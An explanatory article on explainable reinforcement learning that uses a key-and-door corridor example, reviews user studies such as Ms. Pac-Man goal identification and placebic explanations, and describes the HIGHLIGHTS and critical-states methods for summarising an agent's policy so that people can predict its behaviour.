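# Can people predict what an AI agent will do from a summary of its policy?

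## What is a policy summary, and what would it mean to understand an agent from one?

A policy summary is a short account of how an artificial agent behaves across many situations. Such an agent observes a situation, acts, and repeats the process in the situation that results. Examples include a program playing a video game and a controller running the traffic lights at a junction. The agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. In many modern agents, that rule is encoded in the weights of a neural network, which people cannot simply read. Researchers therefore produce something smaller that people can read or watch, such as a few video clips, a diagram, a list of rules or a paragraph of text. This work belongs to a field called explainable reinforcement learning. Most of these agents learned to act through reinforcement learning, a method that uses trial, error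 and a numerical reward.

People want policy summaries because they have to decide whether to deploy, trust, correct or stop an agent, and each decision depends on predicting what the agent will do. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) observed in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that without some understanding of how an agent works, it is hard to intervene when necessary or to trust it to act safely. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list situations where people need this understanding. Developers check an agent before release, people coordinate with it while working alongside it, and investigators trace faults afterwards. Someone who may need to stop the agent has to predict its next few actions in one situation, while someone approving a release needs to know how it will act in situations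 where nobody has yet observed it.

### A corridor with a key and a door

Much of the research uses grid worlds, small maps made of squares. In the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a standard practice environment, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door with it and get to a green goal square. A simpler version, a corridor of six squares, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The key is on square 1, the agent starts on square 3, a locked door fills square 5, and the goal is square 6. The agent has two actions, left and right. It collects the key by stepping onto square 1, and it can walk through the door only if it has the key.

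The state is the part of the agent's situation at one step that bears on what the agent does. Here it consists of the square the agent is on and whether it has the key. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, in this case 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. This is close to common practice. In the key-and-door grid of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent also earns a reward only at the goal, though the size of the reward depends on how many steps the agent took.

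*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the general form, called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. A policy, written π, assigns either one action to every state or a probability to each action in every state. A good policy for the corridor fits in a sentence: go left until you have the key, then go right.

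To compare actions, researchers use the Q-value. Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Usually a discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it, so that

Q(s, a) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for action a itself, r₂ the reward for the action after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9 the corridor gives these values on square 3:

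| State | Q(s, left) | Q(s, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Square 3, without the key | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Square 3, with the key | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The first entry comes from counting moves. If an agent without the key goes left, it needs two moves to reach the key and five more to reach the goal. It gets the reward of 1 on the seventh move, after six rounds of discounting, so going left has a value of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Going right first adds two moves, one out and one back, for a total of nine, so its value is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Once the agent has the key, going right has the higher value because the goal is three moves to the right.

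None of the four actions earns an immediate reward, so they differ only in what happens later. The gap between the best and worst Q-values in a state also measures how much the choice of action matters there, and some methods use it to pick clips. A trained agent has only estimates of its Q-values, and these can be wrong.

### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a classification

Explainable AI developed around classifiers, programs that take one input, such as a photograph, and return one label. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) trace this to the priorities of a research programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They argue that methods built for one-off decisions leave out part of the explanation when applied to agents. Their example is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output.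 These scores may show what influenced an agent's choice of action, but they leave out how the action serves the agent's longer-term aim and how the agent will deal with the consequences.

In the corridor, feature attribution on square 3 might correctly show that the missing key had a large influence on the move to the left. A person who did not know about the door would still find the move confusing, since the goal is to the right. The explanation they need is about square 5, which the agent will not reach for another six moves.

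When a classifier identifies a photograph, its answer can be checked against a label a person has given, such as "cat", and an explanation can start from whether the classifier was right. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) points out that agents usually lack such labels, and that training pushes an agent to raise its total reward over an episode (one run from start to finish), which shapes its individual actions only indirectly. A step away from the goal can therefore look like an error even when it is the best move available.

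The observer and the agent may see different things. In the key-and-door grid described above, the agent observes only the five-by-five patch of squares in front of it, while a person looking at the map sees the whole grid. A detour that looks pointless to that person can be sensible for an agent that has not yet seen the key.

The number of states also makes an agent hard to summarise. The corridor has eight before the goal, few enough to list. In a version of *Door Key* sixteen squares wide, the agent also has a heading and must turn before it can move in a new direction. Counting squares, headings and the condition of the key and door, a single layout has something like one or two thousand states, and a video game or a robot has vastly more. People cannot review an agent's behaviour in all of them, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement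 Learning Agents* (2022) gives this as a reason for summaries that contain a small, fixed number of fragments from episodes. Any summary short enough to use leaves out most states, and the reader has to infer what the agent would do in them.

### Summaries of a policy and explanations of one decision

A policy summary describes an agent's behaviour across many states. It answers questions like "What does it generally do?", while a single-decision explanation answers questions like "Why did it go left just now?" by accounting for one action in one state. Researchers have built different tools for the two kinds of question. A single-decision explanation might highlight the parts of the screen that influenced the action, or describe the smallest change to the situation that would have made the agent act differently. The literature calls single-decision explanations local and policy summaries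 global, a division that *TREX* (2026) still treats as standard.

Saulières's survey, which covers papers up to 2024, counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain an action and only 13 that explain a particular stretch of behaviour from start to finish. The first two categories overlap, because a set of rules for the whole policy also explains any single action: a reader can look up which rule applied. But an explanation of one action, such as the move on square 3, does not settle what the agent would do on square 4, or in a corridor with two keys.

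Summaries come in four main forms, and the corridor agent could have any of them.

- Clips show selected stretches of behaviour, for instance the few seconds in which the agent walks away from the goal, takes the key and turns round.
- A diagram groups similar states into nodes and joins them with arrows: "no key, heading left" leads to "has key, heading right", which leads to the goal.
- Rules state conditions and actions, as a list or as a branching tree: if the agent lacks the key, left; otherwise, right.
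- Text describes the behaviour in ordinary sentences, such as "the agent fetches the key before it approaches the door".

Papers use the term "policy summary" differently. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) defines the task as extracting pairs of states and actions that characterise the agent's behaviour globally, which covers little besides clips. Saulières also uses the term mostly for selected behaviour, and calls rules and diagrams "interpretable policies". Other papers use it more broadly. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, includes the descriptions of behaviour that Hayes and Shah produced for robot controllers in 2017. The broad sense is more useful here because all four forms serve the same purpose for a person who has to guess the agent's next move.

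### Fidelity and understanding

A summary helps a reader predict an agent only if it accurately describes the agent and the reader understands it correctly.

Fidelity is how often an explanation, read correctly, agrees with what the agent does. A researcher can measure it without recruiting participants, by running the agent through a thousand states, applying the rules to the same states and counting how often the actions match. Someone who understands an agent has a mental model of it, a working idea of how it behaves, that yields correct predictions. A researcher has to ask them questions to find out whether they have one.

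Researchers have mostly measured the first. According to Gyevnar and Towers, they overwhelmingly prefer to measure fidelity and the agent's own task performance, and they persistently neglect human evaluation. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely in explainable reinforcement learning, 55 include a test of the method on users.

A little arithmetic shows what the neglect can hide. Suppose the agent has two possible actions. Let f be the probability that the summary, read correctly, gives the agent's action in a given state, and let r be the probability that the reader reads it correctly. Suppose too that the two kinds of error are independent. The reader can then be right in two ways. Either the summary is right and the reader reads it correctly, which has probability rf, or the summary is wrong and the reader misreads it, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − f). In the second case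 the errors cancel, because with two actions the opposite of the wrong answer is the right one. So

P(correct prediction) = rf + (1 − r)(1 − f).

If an agent follows the rule "left without the key, right with it" in nine states out of ten, the rule's fidelity is f = 0.9. If a reader misreads the rule one time in five because they overlook whether the agent has the key, r = 0.8. The reader then predicts the agent's action correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, whereas a paper that reported only fidelity would give 0.9.

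A less faithful summary can produce better predictions if people read it more accurately. With f = 1 the formula reduces to r, so people who read a perfectly faithful summary correctly 60% of the time predict the agent correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If a short rule matches the agent in only 85% of states but people read it correctly 95% of the time, their predictions are right 81.5% of the time. Pruning a large decision tree down to a few branches makes the same tradeoff, giving up some fidelity to make the tree easier to read.

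The same formula, rearranged, gives the general relation:

P − ½ = 2(r − ½)(f − ½).

The reader's advantage over a coin toss is a product of two factors, so a low value of either one limits how much raising the other can help. At r = ½, raising the fidelity makes no difference. In the worked example, raising the fidelity from 0.9 to 1 would lift the prediction rate from 0.74 to 0.80, while raising r to 1 would lift it to 0.90.

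The model is a simplification. With more than two actions, the errors seldom cancel, because someone who misreads a wrong summary will usually predict a third action, not the one the agent takes. It is also doubtful that the summary's errors and the reader's errors are independent. The odd states in which a simple rule fails may well be the ones that people find confusing, and a reader with common sense may overrule a summary that looks wrong.

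The 74% figure also means little without the baseline accuracy, the score a person would reach without the summary. The corridor agent makes seven moves on its way to the goal, five of them to the right, so someone who has read nothing and answers "right" every time scores 71%. Accuracy per move also overstates how well a person can predict the whole route. If errors at each step were independent, a person who is right 74% of the time would predict all seven moves correctly in about 12% of attempts.

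Fidelity also means something slightly different for each form of summary. A clip shows what really happened, but it can mislead through what it omits. *I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that if two agents act alike in the moments a selection method picks as important, their clips may look alike even if one agent is far more capable overall. Rules and diagrams often describe a simplified copy of the policy, fitted to examples of the agent's behaviour. Milani and colleagues caution that the copy may fail in situations missing from those examples, and that even when it doesn't, the reader is studying the copy rather than the policy itself.

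A written summary is harder to separate from the reader's interpretation of it, because a sentence like "the agent prefers safe routes" has no single correct translation into moves. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, worries that fluent explanations can give people a false sense of understanding, and that more abstract prose is harder to check against the agent. Written summaries are meant to spare readers the work of inferring a pattern from fragments, which many people do seem to find difficult. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which proposes having a language model write the summaries, is motivated by earlier experiments in which users of existing explanations still struggled to form accurate mental models of agents.

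## How is understanding of an agent tested, and are people's own ratings enough?

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers either set people a task that should require them to understand the agent, or ask them how well they think they understand it. Gyevnar and Towers call these objective and subjective measures, and say that researchers in explainable reinforcement learning who do test on people commonly favour the subjective kind. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Mark Towers and three colleagues, October 2025) cites a count from the 2024 version of Milani and colleagues' survey, in which only 16 of 74 papers included any user study. That share is close to the one in Saulières's larger sample.

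### Tests with a right answer

Most objective tests of explanations for agents have used action prediction, in which a researcher shows someone a state and asks what the agent will do next. The researcher can easily mark the answer by running the policy on the same state. Gyevnar and Towers suggest harder variants, in which people predict the next several actions or pick the action that the agent rates worst. If the agent's actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, the researcher has to offer a short list of options, and those options partly determine how hard the question is.

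What a test measures depends on whether people can still see the explanation when they answer. *ReShap* (2026), which proposes a way to make agents interpretable, gives participants selected states from Atari games along with the interpretable policy, and has them work out by hand which action follows. A high score shows that people can apply the policy when it is in front of them. That is enough for an auditor with time to look things up, but someone watching an agent in operation also has to remember the policy and apply it quickly.

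People can also predict well without knowing why the agent acts as it does. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the important stretch, with an accuracy that varied by group. Among the 51 people with fully accurate heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test labels. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of those 23 described the peaks and valleys. Nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these 11 may have understood the pattern but found it hard to put into words. Others had probably learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule.

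An agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so correctly predicting the next one is weak evidence that a person knows what that goal is. Action prediction also limits which explanations researchers can test, because an explanation that mentions the next action gives away the answer.

Asking people to predict what the agent would do in an altered state comes closer to testing whether they know its rule. Suppose the corridor agent is on square 3 without the key, but the door is now open. Someone who has learned the rule "left without the key, right with it" will predict left. Someone who has learned that the agent fetches the key to get through the door may predict right. Both mental models give the same predictions in every ordinary state of the corridor and differ only in the altered one. The researcher can run the agent to see which prediction is correct, and an agent that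 has only encountered locked doors may well go left.

Gyevnar and Towers propose a test in which people find a change to the state that would make the agent act differently, either by choosing from a set of altered states or by editing the state on screen. Checking a proposed change is simple, but finding the smallest change that works can take a lot of computation. The test is also awkward to use with counterfactual explanations, because they describe such changes and so tend to contain the answer.

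In a goal identification test, the researcher trains several agents in the same environment, each with its own reward function, then shows people one of them and asks which goal it was trained to pursue. The right answer is known because the researcher wrote the reward function. Towers and colleagues prefer this to action prediction because it concerns what the agent was trained to maximise. But knowing the goal isn't enough to predict an agent's actions, since two agents with the same goal can take different routes, and a badly trained agent may pursue its goal clumsily. People also choose from a list that always includes the right goal, an advantage that someone investigating a faulty agent would not have.

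Sub-goals, such as fetching the key, come between the next action and the final goal. Gyevnar and Towers think predicting these would be the most useful test for long episodes, but they know of no objective way to establish what an agent's sub-goal is. A researcher would have to label states by hand, and the labels would depend partly on the researcher's interpretation. A related test, which Towers and colleagues credit to Huber and colleagues (2023), avoids this problem by asking people to name an agent's two most important sources of reward, because researchers can check the answers against the weights in the agent's reward function.

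In agent identification, people match a summary to the agent it describes, for instance by watching two agents play and deciding which one the summary fits. Success shows that the summary contains something distinctive and that people can notice it. But they may succeed by noticing one obvious difference, such as that only one agent ever opens doors, without learning anything else about either agent. The difficulty of the task depends heavily on how similar the researcher makes the agents.

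Choosing the better agent is closer to a decision someone might really have to make. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used this test. According to Towers and colleagues, the researchers ranked reward functions from the best human behaviour down to the irrational, trained an agent on each, and asked people to choose the better agent from random pairs. A person can pass this test with only a general impression of competence, without being able to predict any particular move. Someone who predicts both agents well may also fail it, by preferring the agent that the researchers ranked lower.

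For people who work alongside agents, Gyevnar and Towers add measures of how much of a task the team completes, how often its members get in each other's way, and how long the work takes. A team can do well on these measures without using the explanation, so the results are better evidence of how useful an explanation is for making decisions than of anyone's mental model. They also suggest recording how long people take to answer each question as a rough sign of mental effort, but warn that these times are very noisy.

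### What a score has to beat

The baseline accuracy also determines how much room a summary has to improve people's predictions. Suppose an agent moves forward in 70% of the test states and turns in the other 30%, so that always answering "forward" scores 70%. If a group that has studied the summary scores 74%, it has gained 4 percentage points out of a possible 30, or 13% of the possible gain:

(74 − 70) / (100 − 70) ≈ 0.13.

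On a test with two equally common answers, the baseline is 50%, so the same 74% would be 48% of the possible gain over the baseline. With four equally common answers, the baseline is 25%, so it would be 65%.

People do not always find the best guessing strategy. Someone who knows that the agent moves forward 70% of the time might answer "forward" 70% of the time and "turn" 30% of the time, without knowing which states call for which. That person would score only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. A summary could therefore raise a group's score from 58% to 70% just by teaching people that "forward" is the best single guess, even if they learn nothing about when the agent turns.

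An average score also doesn't show which states people predict correctly. A group scores 74% if it correctly predicts 74% of both the forward moves and the turns, but also if it predicts 90% of the forward moves and only 37% of the turns. The turns probably matter most to someone supervising the agent. Researchers can report a separate score for each action, or choose test states so that all the answers are equally common, as Baer and colleagues did with their two classes. However, a score on balanced states no longer shows how often people would be wrong in the agent's normal operation.

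Small gains are hard to detect. Baer and colleagues calculated that with 50 people in each group, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. On the same assumptions, they would miss a real gain of 4 points about two times in three.

The 70% baseline is calculated, and real people without a summary may do better or worse. They can see the map and have common sense, so most would guess that an agent standing next to a key will pick it up. If a group without the summary scores 73%, then the summary accounts for only one point of the other group's four-point lead over the "forward" strategy. For this reason, Gyevnar and Towers recommend a no-explanation condition in every study. They suggest that some studies could instead give the comparison group a plain description of the agent's next action, without the reasons for it. Either way, the comparison group should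 get as much practice with the agent as everyone else, or what people learned from practice will be mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

Baer and colleagues had no group that saw the curves without heatmaps, and they point out that they therefore cannot tell why people with the least accurate heatmaps predicted at close to chance. Those heatmaps may have contained nothing useful, or they may have distracted people from a pattern they could have found on their own.

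The test also needs states that were not in the summary. Suppose a clip shows the corridor agent on square 3, without the key, going left. A question about square 3 tests only whether people remember the clip. For square 4 they have to infer the answer, and for a new corridor with the key and the door in different places they need to know the rule. A study that averages over all three could report good understanding because people remembered the clips well. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) asks for a clear rationale for the choice of test cases. Random states are fair, but they tend to include many where the action is obvious, which raises the baseline. Hand-picked states make the test harder, but they let researchers favour, perhaps unintentionally, the cases their method explains well.

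### Identifying an agent's goal in Ms. Pac-Man

Towers and colleagues compared four explanations on one objective test and collected people's ratings at the same time. They used *Ms. Pac-Man*, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. An energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained agents for four goals:

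- eat dots, with a reward for every dot;
- eat energy pills and ghosts, with a reward for each;
- survive, with a reward for every step without losing a life;
- lose a life, with a penalty for every step alive.

They included the last goal to see whether people could recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

The 100 participants, recruited online, saw a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision and chose one of the four goals. Each participant answered four questions for each type of explanation, giving 400 answers per type. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

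People identified the goal 53.0% of the time when they saw a video from the agent's training that began in a similar situation. They did so 34.9% of the time with a forecast, in words and a chart, of the agent's expected rewards over the next 40 steps, 28.7% with a sentence describing its next action, and 22.5% with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influence that action. If all 400 answers were independent guesses, the score would fall between about 21% and 29% in 19 out of 20 studies, so the last two results are consistent with guessing.

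The results are similar for the number of people who got at least three of their four questions right. About 5 people in 100 would do this by guessing. With the training video, 44 people did, compared with 9 for the reward forecast, 8 for the next action and 5 for the saliency map.

The reward forecast did less well than its average suggests. People identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but were close to chance on the other three goals. Only that agent had negative rewards, so people could recognize it from a minus sign in the forecast. The description of the next action also had one good result, 46.5% for the agent trained to survive. But people who saw that explanation answered "survive" to 36% of all their questions, so they would have scored about 36% on that agent even if their answers had nothing to do with which agent they saw. Towers and colleagues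 suspect that people preferred to believe an agent would try to stay alive. With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. People may have looked at the highlighted parts of the screen and inferred a goal that a human player would have had.

Even with the training video, many people confused agents whose goals lead to similar behaviour. They correctly identified the agent that hunts pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the one that eats dots only 40.5% of the time. They mistook the dot eater for the hunter more often than they identified it correctly.

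After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each level, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 80.0% (5) | 31.2% (32) | 48.9% (92) | 55.9% (213) | 60.3% (58) |
| Reward forecast | 56.2% (16) | 30.6% (72) | 32.6% (132) | 36.9% (149) | 35.5% (31) |
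| Next action in words | 55.6% (9) | 28.6% (42) | 28.7% (129) | 29.7% (172) | 20.8% (48) |
| Saliency map | 21.4% (14) | 16.9% (83) | 25.2% (115) | 23.8% (143) | 24.4% (45) |

Overall, people were confident or very confident in 859 of the 1,600 answers, and 38% of those were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. Confidence was therefore only slightly informative about accuracy, and much of the difference arises because people were both more confident and more accurate with the training video. Within the training video condition, accuracy rose steadily with confidence, excluding the five "very unconfident" answers. The most confident answers were right only 20.8% of the time when people saw the description of the next action.

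The participants also rated each type of explanation as a whole. When rating how well each helped them understand the agent's goal on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the training video 3.56 and the description of the next action 3.50, although their accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. The reward forecast came second in accuracy but last in every rating. Towers and colleagues think people disliked it because it was the most technical and required some idea of what a reward is. Answering time was of little use in place of ratings, because correct and incorrect answers took about equally long for three of the explanations. Correct answers took longer only with the description of the next action.

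Towers and colleagues list several things they would change. Some participants wrote that the task or the explanations confused them, so poor instructions may account for part of the low accuracy. Participants answered only four questions for each explanation, so one mistake changes a person's score by 25 percentage points. The survey tested comprehension at the start but did not check later whether people were still paying attention. The agents also sometimes made moves that served their own goals poorly, which would make those goals harder to recognise from any explanation.

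The results have two further limits as evidence about policy summaries. First, no group saw the game without an explanation. The description of the next action is close to the substitute that Gyevnar and Towers had proposed for such a group, and the training video added about 24 points over it. Second, each question concerned a single moment of play. The training video resembles a clip from a demonstration summary, but nobody saw a selection of clips covering the agent's behaviour as a whole, so the study provides more evidence about what different kinds of information convey than about summaries of a full policy.

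### Questionnaires about satisfaction

The best-known questionnaire in the field is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale from Hoffman and colleagues. People rate how much they agree with statements about an explanation, for instance that they understand it, that it is detailed enough, that it seems complete, and that it helps them judge when to trust the system. The scale is designed to measure how well people feel they understand the system, which is how Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction.

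Hoffman and colleagues checked the satisfaction scale in two ways. At a meeting of DARPA-funded researchers, 35 practitioners judged whether each draft statement was essential to measuring satisfaction. Then eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. Explanations that experts had written to be good scored 42.75 on average, and deliberately poor ones, which were sparse and partly wrong, scored 30.00. The difference was large but did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid, but Baer and colleagues describe it as not psychometrically validated and treated their own results from it as exploratory.

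Neither check involved a prediction, so the dispute matters less than it might seem. At most, the exercise with eight volunteers shows that people rate a good text higher than a thin, inaccurate one. It does not show that a satisfying explanation also produces a good mental model, which Hoffman and colleagues present as a hypothesis.

Adding more rating questions doesn't necessarily help, because they may all measure the same general impression. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), ratings of most qualities, including satisfaction, completeness and trust, rose and fell together across 30 scenarios. Baer and colleagues used five statements adapted from Hoffman's scale and found that the ratings correlated with one another at 0.65 to 0.83, but with prediction accuracy at 0.24 at most.

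### Explanations that contain no information

Placebic explanations have the form of an explanation but tell people nothing they don't already know. Researchers can use them to test directly whether satisfaction ratings depend on the information in an explanation. If people rate placebic explanations as highly as real ones, a high rating is not evidence that an explanation informed anyone.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tried this with chess. Online participants practised on puzzles that each had a single correct sequence of moves, and a computer assistant recommended the right move when they made a mistake. One group got only the recommendation. Another also got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". The third got an "actionable" explanation, which gave information people could reuse, such as "This forks the king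 and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved new puzzles without help and filled in a questionnaire.

People scored higher on a puzzle if they used fewer moves and less time. On the test puzzles, the average score was 0.129 with actionable explanations, 0.102 with placebic ones and 0.110 with none. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant. The placebic group had done well in practice, but its average score fell by 21% without the assistant. Yet on the questionnaire, the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the assistant or in how much they thought its explanations had helped.

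This evidence has several weaknesses. The actionable group did not significantly outperform the group without explanations, so a study with only those two groups would have found no clear benefit. Shymanski and colleagues excluded 163 of 371 test attempts because people gave up, took too long or made too many mistakes, which leaves out many of the worst failures. With only 96 completed questionnaires, the study could have missed a real difference in ratings. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the study shows how people respond to good and empty explanations but not whether a program can generate the good ones.

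In a larger experiment that addresses the problem with the ratings, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), the same team asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. The right answers came from an online calculator. After practice, people with actionable explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group with no explanations. The actionable group was again significantly more accurate than the placebic group but not than the group with no explanations, though it earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than both.

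This time the researchers tested whether the ratings were equal, which is a stronger claim than failing to find a difference. The two explanation groups' satisfaction with the assistant differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers could not establish either a difference or equality in how helpful the groups found the explanations.

The Social Security study also contains the best evidence in favour of ratings. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (a correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and found the explanations more helpful (−0.32), although satisfaction with the assistant itself was unrelated to error. It would therefore be too strong to say that ratings are unrelated to understanding. But participants filled in the questionnaire after seeing the correct answer and their own error on every test question,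 so they may have been reporting how well they had just done. Shymanski and colleagues similarly interpret the ratings as reflecting people's performance more than the quality of the explanations.

Neither experiment tested a policy summary. In both, people had to learn to do a task well, and the system always recommended the best option, so predicting its recommendation meant finding the best option. If an agent had faults, knowing how to do the task well would not be enough to predict it, because a person would also have to predict its mistakes.

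### When people's judgments of their own understanding are reliable

Baer and colleagues avoided the problem of feedback by not telling participants the right answers during the test. They also varied the quality of the explanation by shifting the heatmap to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch that determined the class. Average prediction accuracy was 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% respectively, where guessing gives 50%. With fully accurate heatmaps, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the two groups with the worst heatmaps, 40% and 37% still agreed, although no one in either group got more than 75% of the answers right and most were near chance.

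Ratings were related to accuracy only in the group with fully accurate heatmaps, where the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. The relationship came mainly from people who predicted well. Among those who scored below 80%, ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy. These splits involve about 25 people each, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

The *Ms. Pac-Man* results fit the same pattern. Participants' confidence rose with accuracy for the training video, the one explanation that clearly worked, but was a poor or misleading guide to accuracy for the others. This is probably because people need some understanding of an agent to notice what they don't understand about it. If so, ratings are least reliable for bad explanations, which are the ones researchers most need to detect. Both studies recruited people online and gave them unfamiliar tasks, so specialists who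 know the domain may judge their own understanding better.

### What ratings are still good for

Ratings do measure preference, which affects whether people use an explanation. In the *Ms. Pac-Man* study, the reward forecast conveyed at least one goal that the description of the next action did not, although people liked the description better. But people who find an explanation tiresome may stop reading it. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend that studies include questions about confidence and helpfulness as well as objective tests. Preference ratings for text summaries call for the same caution, because fluent writing may please people whether or not it helps them predict.

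Ratings are also easy to collect, which makes them useful while a design is still changing. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) recommends them for collecting the views of domain experts and AI specialists during the design cycle. Open-ended comments can be even more useful. Towers and colleagues learned from them that some participants had not understood what to do. Hoffman and colleagues advise researchers to ask people to justify their predictions and to use more than one method to probe a mental model, because people who do well on one may do badly on another.

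Ratings are most informative when compared with the same person's accuracy. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) holds that an explanation should raise trust and satisfaction only where the increase is justified, and a researcher can check this only by measuring accuracy as well as ratings. If people rate their confidence in each prediction, the researcher can see whether they are right more often when they feel sure. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, but raises the share of answers that people are sure about from 50% to 90%. At least 30% of all their answers are then both confident and wrong, and people have little reason to check those answers before acting on them.

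## Do short selections of an agent's behaviour help people predict it?

A demonstration summary shows selected clips of an agent at work, or selected states with the action the agent took in each. A full recording would be mostly dull, like an hour of a self-driving car stuck in traffic, and viewers might stop paying attention before the agent did anything revealing.

In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) proposed an algorithm that automatically selects which parts of an agent's behaviour to show. They compared its output to the videos that scouting agencies make of athletes, though a summary of an agent should also include its failures. Researchers have since adapted the algorithm or used it as a baseline.

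### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

The algorithm scores each state by its importance, which is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over the available actions a.

Suppose the three actions in a state have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 9.8. The importance is 0.2, because the worst action is almost as good as the best. If the Q-values are 10, 2 and −5, the importance is 15, and a wrong move could ruin the episode. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, importance tends to be high when a ghost is very close or when the agent has a chance to eat an energy pill.

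The selection works as follows, with the settings that Amir and Amir used.

1. Run the agent through 50 simulated games and score each state as the agent reaches it.
2. If the summary has fewer than five clips, add a clip for this state. If it is full, add the clip only if the state scores higher than the lowest-scoring state in the summary, and remove that one.
3. Include the surrounding steps, so that viewers can follow what is happening. Each clip has 40 steps, 10 of them after the important state.
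4. After adding a clip, wait 50 steps before considering another state, so that clips don't overlap.

If a fairly important moment comes shortly before a much more important one, the algorithm selects the first and, because of the waiting period, never evaluates the second.

The five highest-scoring states may also be five nearly identical escapes from a ghost. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, deals with this by comparing each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary. Suppose a full summary includes an escape that scores 15, and its lowest-scoring clip, at 6, shows a chance to eat an energy pill. If a new escape scores 12, HIGHLIGHTS would replace the energy pill clip with it and show two escapes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the new escape with the old one and leave the summary unchanged because the new one scores lower.

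People don't necessarily need help predicting what an agent will do in an important state. In the corridor with the key and the door, square 5 scores highest when the agent has the key. Going right has a Q-value of 1 and going left has 0.81, a gap of 0.19. On square 3 without the key, the gap is 0.10. A summary of one state would show the agent stepping onto the goal, which anybody would have guessed, and would leave out the puzzling walk in the other direction. A 40-step clip would include that walk because the corridor is short, but in a longer game a clip of that length might miss such behaviour.

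### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed a selection method that can work from the policy's action probabilities instead of its Q-values. If the policy strongly favours one or a few actions in a state, the state is critical. The measure is entropy, which is low when the probabilities are concentrated and high when they are spread out:

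H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of the actions.

If three actions have probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the entropy is about 1.58, almost the maximum. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.16. A state counts as critical if its entropy is below a threshold the researcher sets.

This works only if the agent acts randomly when its choice makes little difference. Ordinary training can produce a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, however small the advantage, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that rewards randomness as well as success, so the agent acts predictably only where varying its actions would make it do worse.

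They also tried a version based on Q-values, which subtracts the average Q-value in a state from the highest. It was more reliable in practice than the entropy version, because agents could learn to raise their entropy without behaving more randomly. For instance, if a simulator treats every steering command beyond some limit as a full turn, a policy can vary its commands beyond that limit and still steer the same way each time.

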